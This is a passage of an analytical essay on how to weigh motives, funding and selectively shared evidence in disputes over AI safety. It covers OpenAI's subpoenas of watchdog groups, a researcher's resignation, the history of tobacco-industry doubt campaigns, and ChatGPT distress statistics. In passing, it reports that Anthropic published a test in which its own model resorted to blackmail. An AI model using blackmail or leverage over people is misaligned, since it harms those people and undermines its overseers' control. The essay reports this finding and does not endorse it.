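OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of the lawsuit Elon Musk had brought to stop its restructuring. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

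Kwon's question was fair, because readers should have relied less on Encode's criticism if a competitor had paid for it. Encode's funding was linked to a competitor, although not to Musk. Encode's website lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder, and the fund says it recommended that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, give Encode $516,000 in 2025. The Daily Wire, in an article about a later dispute, reported that the researcher Parker Thayer had found this on the organisations' own websites. The link is a reason to check Encode's claims more carefully, but it is not evidence that Tallinn told Encode what to say. It is even less evidence that the restructuring was a good idea or that SB 53 was a bad bill, since anyone could judge the bill by reading it.

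The subpoena also covered much more than the names of funders. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduced the nine requests that Kwon had published, including one for all of Encode's funding sources and another for all its documents and communications about SB 53, whether or not they concerned Musk. Kwon answered that lawyers normally begin with broad wording and then negotiate, that delivery by a deputy was common, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Calvin disputed the last point because OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed certain federal or international safety agreements.

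Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. He said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said it instead wanted, in practice, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon said that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position, and that this raised the same questions about money and coordination.

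Whatever its motive, OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, was making legal demands of tiny organisations that had to pay lawyers to respond. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, publicly warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that he considered it legitimate for the company to join debates about regulation.

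Pressure of this kind can mislead the public even if nobody believes the accusation. Suppose watchdogs object 60% of the time when a company has done something dangerous and 10% of the time when it has not. A reader who puts the probability of danger at 0.20 and then hears no objection should lower it to 0.10. If legal threats deter half of those who would have objected, silence is weaker evidence of safety, and the reader should lower the estimate only to about 0.16. A reader who doesn't know about the threats will still lower it to 0.10 and so underestimate the danger. There is no sign that the subpoenas silenced Encode or the Midas Project, both of which spoke out. It is much harder to find out whether other groups kept quiet.

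OpenAI kept questioning the groups' funding. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" over who was funding them, and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle whether the subpoenas were reasonable.

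Some of the broader charges about money have a factual basis too. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for public hostility to AI. A source cited by Fortune (2025) named Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as "by far" the largest donor. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks because it also wanted to realise the technology's benefits. ControlAI, a British safety group, pays video creators to spread its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

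Donors like these may not change anyone's beliefs. They can choose people who already agree with them and help them reach more people. In that case, listeners should be careful about treating ten groups with the same donor as ten independent warnings, but they have no reason to think that the staff are insincere or their arguments bad. The same applies to commentators whom the AI industry pays to oppose regulation.

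### "Doomers" and the attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police found a document in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity. A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He called one extreme in the debate "the doomers" and said they have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He also made fun of people who expect AI to give everyone a beach house and time to paint (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*).

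Lehane had good reason to worry about violence. People who speak to millions should think about what a disturbed listener might do, and should say clearly that violence is wrong. But the risk that a warning could lead to violence doesn't show that the warning is false. Calling someone a "doomer" also treats their claim about machines as a fact about their temperament. A person can think well of humanity and still doubt that engineers will be able to control a system much cleverer than themselves.

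The label also fits some of OpenAI's own statements. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compared this with the extinction statement he signed in 2023 and a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The column disclosed that its writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That is a reason to treat the writer's opinion of Altman with some caution, but readers can look up the quotations.

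Developers also attack each other's motives. In a memo to staff that Platformer reported the same week, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, described Anthropic's story as one of fear and restriction, in which "a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that its leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

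### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

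Much of the response was about Coxon himself. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called his resignation "an op" because he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, might still own shares in OpenAI, and once had links to the British campaign group Newspeak. It added that three people from AI policy groups had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It concluded that Anthropic probably wanted to frighten the public into accepting rules that would eliminate its competitors.

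Some of these details are true. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and still had equity in OpenAI. But he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would vest, so he no longer had anything to gain from a rise in its valuation. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

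The quick reposts are very weak evidence of a coordinated plan. People who campaign on AI policy for a living would probably share a dramatic resignation from Anthropic whether or not they knew about it beforehand. If the chance of three such reposts was 90% with a plan and 60% without one, a reader who initially put the probability of a plan at 10% should raise it only to about 14%. The shared funder adds little evidence, because a fund that supports many groups in a small field will have supported almost any three of them. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anybody.

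Even a coordinated announcement could have been accurate. Coxon's character matters more for some of his claims than for others. Listeners had to trust him when he said that senior people at the companies privately feared AI could kill everyone, until Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues did believe this. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Daily Wire thought such support from current employees made a plot more plausible, but it had also treated Coxon's short time at the company as suspicious. If an outsider's warning and an insider's agreement both count as signs of a plot, it is hard to see what Anthropic's staff could have said that would not count as one.

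Coxon's other main claim was that AI might actually destroy humanity. His few months at Anthropic matter little here, because listeners can consider the argument for themselves. The Daily Wire did respond to the argument, saying that most critical infrastructure is physically separate from the internet and that Coxon had never explained how AI could get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. These objections don't depend on his shares or his past, and a reader learns more from them than from the rest of the article. The article also said that the concerns should be taken seriously whatever the motives of the people raising them.

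### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was attacking people like Coxon. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and sorted posts from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work, is a "doomer cult". Another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, to political groups with industry backing, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups.

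Johnston's findings are useful but should be read with caution. He is a party to the dispute because he founded a watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed. He searched for hostile posts, so he was bound to find many, and he did not run a similar search for posts supporting Coxon. The number of hostile posts would probably have risen suddenly even without a campaign, because a post with more than 170 million views would provoke people who disagreed with it. Some of the most active accounts had no known ties to the industry, as Johnston acknowledges, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

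Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the idea that AI is dangerous, and that they deserve scepticism too. He concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". This is a good reply to the claim that only one side has money, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether AI is dangerous, because the investors could profit from opposing regulation and still be right.

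### Do developers warn of danger in order to sell?

Developers who warn about their own technology face the same kind of attack from opposing sides. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Many critics of the industry agree with him about the motive. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* called the executives' warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". It argued that the pitch was aimed at investors, governments and business customers, who may be impressed by a product that frightens other people.

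In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere, based on his years of reporting on companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Neither these responses nor Albergotti's judgement gives an outsider much to check.

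In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) addressed the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He called all three versions "clearly false" and offered evidence that outsiders can check. He argued first that experts without a stake in these companies are just as worried. Many academics have said so in surveys, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, have devoted themselves to warning the public. He also cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

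Alexander's second reason was that the leaders of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion of how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he already worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. Because he had nothing to sell in 2013, his concern at that time is strong evidence that he did not invent his fear to help Anthropic.

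His third reason was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This reason is weaker, because companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a message that alarms the public may still attract investors.

The Obsolete Newsletter had tested the theory another way in late 2024, by looking at whether the heads of the biggest technology companies warned of extinction, as they would be expected to if such talk were good for business. Most played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. This is evidence against the idea that the whole industry benefits from fear, but it is weaker evidence about younger companies, which needed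 to attract investors and staff and had no other large business to protect.

Alexander shows that the fear is older than the companies, but a company can still choose when to talk about a fear its leaders sincerely hold. Altman warned of extinction in 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 blog post about AI's future did not mention extinction. By September 2026 he was supporting a slowdown. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter suggested instead that he had used the fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it when it became inconvenient. He could have done so even if he was sincere early on, as the newsletter's author accepts he was.

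A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favour rules that it can afford to follow and a small competitor can't, so sincerity doesn't settle the charge of regulatory capture. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, thinks that Anthropic's employees really are worried but that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. The best way to check for capture is to read the rules a company proposes and ask whom they would burden. OpenAI's record doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which companies want strict regulation to keep others out. OpenAI appears to have sought light rules on favourable terms instead. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against California's first major AI safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for serious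 harm if they published safety reports.

Alexander makes a small attack on motive himself. He says that Yann LeCun, the third godfather of AI, is not worried about extinction, and adds that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company". But LeCun was already dismissing these fears years before he founded it, when he worked for Meta. Meta also had an interest in reassuring people, so his earlier view is weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's. Still, if holding a view before founding a company is evidence that Amodei is sincere, it should count for LeCun as well.

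Amodei's 2013 discussion shows that money did not create his belief, but it does not show that the belief was well founded, since sincere people can be wrong. Some people may also have founded AI companies because they already expected AI to be extraordinarily powerful. If so, the leaders' shared concern partly reflects who chose the job.

How much weight a listener should give a developer's warning therefore depends on whether the developer benefits from alarm or from reassurance. Suppose the figures for the paid tester apply to a developer's warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would sound the alarm regardless, because fear helps sell its product, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.55 and should raise a reader's probability of the claim from 0.20 to 0.28. If there is instead a 50% chance that the developer would offer reassurance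 regardless, the warning keeps its full ratio of 5 and should raise the same reader's probability to 0.56. The difference between 0.28 and 0.56 is how much the argument about marketing should matter. Even a reader who accepts the cynical account has no reason to go below 0.20, but people who call the warnings a sales tactic often speak as if they had shown that the danger was not real.

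## Tobacco: how true findings can be selected to mislead

A company can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which true findings they hear about. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and historians know how from internal documents that lawsuits made public in the 1990s. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on that history to model the strategy mathematically. It distinguishes selective sharing, in which a company publicises only the genuine results of other people's research that suit its side, from biased production, in which it funds research and publishes only the results that suit it.

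### The industry's campaign

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the world's largest circulation, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year researchers showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and the press covered the result widely. According to Trinity College's *Fake News*, the heads of almost every major American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953 and agreed to turn to public relations. They hired Hill & Knowlton, whose head, John W. Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to a 2024 review, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that the firm advised them to call for more research instead of denying the findings.

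On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They wrote that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also wrote that eminent doctors had questioned the experiments on mice. Some doctors had, but the companies did not mention how many others found the evidence convincing.

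The companies also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do this and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. Hill & Knowlton managed the committee, whose offices in the Empire State Building were one floor below the firm's own, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favouring the industry and questioned the rest.

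Some of the research the committee supported was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work gave the tobacco companies another cause of the disease to talk about. Someone who heard about asbestos from a cigarette maker learned something true and important, but might have blamed asbestos for deaths that smoking had caused.

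By the late 1960s people in the industry were describing the strategy openly to each other. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson says "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes another passage, which expresses the hope that a public controversy would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have believed that the facts were on his side, but the US Surgeon General had reported on the health hazards of smoking five years earlier. In 1972 Fred Panzer, in a confidential industry memo known as *The Roper Proposal*, described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He called the strategy brilliant but complained that it was only defensive.

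The US government eventually sued the major tobacco companies, and on 17 August 2006, in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, federal judge Gladys Kessler held them liable under civil racketeering law, which deals with organised wrongdoing. She found that they had covered up the risks of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* by the American Lung Association, which had joined the case on the government's side. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, and her ruling barred the companies from reviving it in another form (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific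 community?*).

These documents are better evidence of what the companies intended than of how much difference their campaign made. Smoking was part of ordinary life in the 1950s, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money, so regulation might have come slowly even without the campaign.

### Industry ties and the reviews of passive smoking

Readers who cannot follow a scientific literature often turn to review articles, which summarize the studies and draw an overall conclusion. A reviewer can mislead them by giving too much weight to studies on one side. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 on whether breathing other people's smoke damages health. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without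 knowing who had written it or what hypotheses Barnes and Bero were testing.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted its conclusion. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties as for authors without them. The sample was small, so this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 16 to 477), but even the lower end is a large difference.

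A review's quality and whether it was peer reviewed did not predict its conclusion. Trusting only the good reviews would not have helped a careful reader in 1995 separate those that found harm from those that did not. Checking who had paid the authors would have worked much better.

The result doesn't show that money changed anybody's mind. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Weatherall and colleagues, following work by Bennett Holman and Bruner, call this industrial selection. Either way, a reassuring review that the industry would have obtained whether or not passive smoking was dangerous is weak evidence, like the paid tester's report, even if its author was sincere.

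### A model in which every result is real

Researchers can rerun a simulation without the tobacco industry, which they can't do with history. In the model, everybody knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but at the start nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist begins with a random credence that B is better. Each policy maker begins as a sceptic, with a credence between 0 and 0.5.

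The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone revises their credence by Bayes' rule.
3. Each policy maker hears the results of some of the scientists. Policy makers do no research themselves.
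4. A propagandist looks at every scientist's results, picks out those that make B look worse than A, and sends only those to all the policy makers.
5. The policy makers revise their credences using everything they have heard.

The propagandist invents no findings and has no influence on the scientists. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues found many cases where all the scientists became more than 99% confident that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

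For example, suppose that B succeeds 60% of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40% of the time. Twenty scientists each try B ten times. Each has about a 17% chance of getting fewer than five successes, so on average 3.3 of the twenty will get a result that makes B look bad.

A policymaker starts with a credence of 0.4 that B is the better treatment. One scientist reports a typical result to her, six successes in ten. The propagandist then sends her three other genuine results, each with four successes in ten. Every success is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if B is better, and every failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. Six successes in ten therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.5² = 2.25, and four in ten have a ratio of 1/2.25, or about 0.44.

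| What she hears | Likelihood ratio | Her credence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.40 |
| 6 successes in 10, from a scientist | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 in 10, from the propagandist | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 4 in 10, from the propagandist | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 4 in 10, from the propagandist | 0.44 | 0.12 |

If she had seen all twenty results, she would typically have counted about 120 successes in 200 trials. That would have given a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, and she would have been almost certain of the truth.

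Her arithmetic is correct, but she treats the propagandist's three results as a random sample. Suppose she knew that twenty scientists had run the test and that he would pass on every result below five. If B worked only 40% of the time, she should expect nearly thirteen such results. Seeing only three is about 20,000 times as likely if B is the better treatment, so his message should make her confident that he is wrong.

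Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as rationally updating on all the evidence available to them. This is generous, because a fully rational listener would also consider how the evidence reached her. Weatherall and colleagues do suggest that policy makers could adjust for filtered evidence, and they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. In practice, a listener rarely knows how many studies exist or how a company has filtered them. Knowing the number would often help her more than reading the studies she has been sent.

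### When the propagandist wins

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war in which the scientists a policy maker listens to pull her towards the truth and the propagandist pulls her away. In the example, if all twenty scientists tested B in every round, a policy maker who listened to five of them would on average drift slowly towards the truth, while one who listened to four would drift away from it.

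Small studies help the propagandist because they give misleading results more often. If each scientist tried B a hundred times instead of ten, a result below half would turn up only about once every three rounds. Small differences between the treatments help him for the same reason. Medical research often has both problems because people's bodies vary a lot and large trials are expensive.

Adding scientists can make matters worse. Two hundred scientists running ten trials each would give the propagandist about 33 misleading results per round instead of three, while a busy policy maker might still listen to only one or two scientists. Long scientific debates can also do harm. In earlier models, scientists often did better when they took longer to agree, because they were less likely to settle on a mistake. But if the propagandist is influencing policy makers more than the scientists are, every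 extra round gives him more misleading results to send.

In the version with biased production, the propagandist runs his own tests of B honestly but publishes only those that make it look bad. He does best by running the smallest possible studies. With enough money for a thousand trials, he could run a thousand one-trial studies and publish only the 400 or so failures, making B appear never to work. A single study of all thousand trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. In this version, having more independent scientists does help the policy makers, because the propagandist no longer uses those scientists' results.

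Companies outside the tobacco industry have also held back results. *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Johnson & Johnson failed to tell the US drug regulator about at least twelve tests, carried out over 15 years, that had found asbestos in its talcum powder. The company still says the powder was safe.

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selective sharing is often a better choice for a propagandist than running studies, especially when many scientists are working on a hard problem. It costs less, and critics can't dismiss the results as industry science because the industry had no part in them.

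The results depend on some simplifications. In the model, policy makers can receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policy makers who listened to many scientists. Their results also leave out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which were at most a tenth of the total. The model shows that the tobacco strategy could have worked by this mechanism alone. Together with the documents, this makes it more likely that the campaign delayed regulation, but the model can't be used to estimate by how many years.

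### Balanced journalism

From 1949 to 1987 the US government required broadcasters to present controversial public issues in a balanced way. The tobacco industry used this rule, the Fairness Doctrine, to demand coverage of research that favoured it. Weatherall and colleagues tested the effect of such balance by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who has no wish to mislead. Each round the journalist reports one result in favour of B and one in favour of A. If there is no new result on one side, he reuses an old one. The policy makers have no other source of information.

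These policy makers learned the truth more slowly than those whose journalist reported two results chosen at random, and much more slowly than those who saw every result. The difference was small for some settings, but balanced reporting never sped up learning. In the 60% example, two random results typically multiply the odds that B is better by about 5, while a balanced pair multiplies them by about 1.5. A reader who began with a 0.4 probability that B is better would need about three rounds of random reporting to reach 0.99, but eleven or twelve rounds of balanced reporting.

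Unlike the propagandist, the balanced journalist never convinced the policy makers of a falsehood as long as the scientists were converging on the truth. Results in favour of the better treatment are stronger on average than results against it, so reporting equal numbers of each still slightly favours the better treatment. But a delay in reaching the truth can matter a great deal when people are dying in the meantime.

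Kennedy and Bero (1999) studied how American newspapers and magazines covered passive smoking between 1981 and 1994, while the evidence of harm was growing. Of 272 articles, 168 (62%) concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies the articles cited came from projects or publications that the tobacco industry had sponsored, so reporters did not get this impression mainly from industry research. Newspapers quoted industry representatives in 52% of their articles, and magazines in only 12%. A company may therefore be able to keep a controversy going in the press with very little research of its own, if reporters feel obliged to ask it for comment.

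### Are AI developers following the tobacco playbook?

Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco companies, and the comparison has some support from inside OpenAI. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI could damage the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One wrote in a parting message that the team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work, including studies of where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

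If the former employees are right, this is biased production, and it should change how people read the studies that OpenAI does release. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of finding that AI is good for employment if that is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. A single favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Now suppose the company runs five such studies and publishes only a favourable one. The chance that it has one to publish is over 99% if AI is good for employment and 83% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2.

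The evidence that OpenAI suppressed findings is much weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies. It comes from a few people, most of them anonymous, and nobody has produced an example of a suppressed finding. The case against the tobacco companies became overwhelming only when their internal documents became public. The absence of such documents from AI companies is weak evidence in their favour, since no court has yet examined their files in the same way.

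Some critics who lack documents look for familiar tactics instead. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, listed 28 tactics that the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide maker and a group of climate sceptics had used to manufacture doubt. All five had attacked the design of unfavourable studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, found similar strategies in 68 publications covering eight industries. Such lists help investigators decide where to look, but they are poor at distinguishing guilty companies from innocent ones, because both studies examined attempts to influence or distort science and had no comparison group of honest organisations. A company that has found a real flaw in a study will also attack its design,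 and an honest campaign group will also recruit reputable supporters. Of the five shared tactics, misrepresenting data should count most against a company, and someone has to check the data to show it.

The two industries also differ in important ways. The cigarette makers told the public in 1954 that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Several heads of AI companies now say that their products might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic published a test in which its own model resorted to blackmail. A company whose main aim was to hide every sign of danger would not disclose such things.

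It doesn't rule out selection, though. A developer could publicise dangers that make its models sound powerful and keep quiet about duller ones, such as bad advice or lost jobs. Critics can select too. Suppose that twenty groups test a model that is in fact safe, and three get an alarming result by chance. A campaigner who shares only those three will mislead people in the same way as the propagandist misled the policy maker in the example, but by exaggerating a risk, whereas tobacco companies played theirs down. He may do this honestly, because he thinks the alarming results are more important. Journalists may help him without meaning to, because they prefer striking results.

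A deeper difference is that scientists eventually learned the truth about smoking. They could count deaths among smokers and non-smokers until the answer was beyond reasonable doubt, so historians can now say which findings were misleading. The model also has the right answer built in. Nobody can yet collect comparable evidence on whether future AI will escape human control, so a developer who says that the evidence is uncertain may be sowing doubt or may be right. The comparison with tobacco is better for harms that are already happening, where evidence can accumulate and a company may hold data that others lack, as social media companies did with their internal research on teenagers.

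### What businesses tell US regulators

In one version of the tobacco comparison, some scholars fear that AI companies will capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for evidence of this in 2,664 substantial comments submitted to US agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

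In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of commenter except private individuals. Universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, civil society groups and universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

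This is good evidence against the idea that businesses are flooding the comment process with research. It is weaker evidence about developers in particular, because the 709 business comments came from all kinds of firms. Companies can also influence regulators through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, none of which the study covers. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate.

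Counting citations also doesn't show whether anyone chose them selectively. The propagandist in the model needed only three results to mislead the policy maker, and a comment citing three well-chosen studies could do the same. Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of options that regulators consider, because they cite many sources of every kind. But a campaign group could cite forty studies that all support the same conclusion. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record what commenters argued for or how they used their sources. They interpret businesses' sparse citations as a sign of advocacy, but a firm might cite little because it is describing its own experience. To find out who is selecting, researchers would have to choose a question that many studies have addressed and compare the results each group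 cites with the results of all the studies.

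## Duelling statistics: how accurate figures support opposite conclusions

When a developer and a critic cite accurate figures that seem to contradict each other, they have usually counted different things or divided the same count by different totals. Listeners who don't know this may conclude that one side is lying. A single complete set of data can supply both figures, so the conflict can arise without either side hiding studies the way tobacco companies did.

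### Share or count: distressed people who use ChatGPT

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, repeated that description along with the percentage. The German technology site heise online instead began its report, *ChatGPT*, with "Millions of people worldwide".

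"Millions" overstates 1.2 million, but both reports were otherwise accurate. Someone planning crisis services needs the count, because 1.2 million people may need help regardless of how many others use ChatGPT. Someone who wants to know whether distress is unusually common among users needs the share. If the share stays the same, every additional 100 million weekly users adds 150,000 people to the count. A critic who cites only the count can therefore make a constant rate look like a worsening problem, while a company that cites only the share can hide growth in the number of people affected.

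The time period matters too. A weekly figure of 1.2 million people could mean a yearly total anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people have these conversations every week, to 62 million, if they are different people every week.

OpenAI also warned that its software flags some people by mistake. In a hypothetical case, 0.10% of users really show signs of planning suicide, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. With different error rates, the software could just as easily miss more people than it wrongly flags.

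Neither 0.15% nor 1.2 million is evidence that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. About one adult in twenty reports in the US government's annual survey of drug use and health that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in distress. OpenAI could have found the same 0.15% whether ChatGPT made these people worse, helped them or had no effect. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or follow what happens to people after good and bad replies, to learn which is true.

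The quality of the replies is more relevant, but the choice of figure matters here too. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model met the company's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. This can be reported as an improvement of 14 percentage points or as a 61% cut in failures, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and wrote that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so a critic who multiplied 9% by 1.2 million and announced that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week would be wrong. For ordinary use, OpenAI reported only that failures had fallen by about 65%, and did not publish the starting rate. A 65% fall from 10% leaves 3.5%, while the same fall from 1% leaves 0.35%.

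### Comparison group: driverless cars and human drivers

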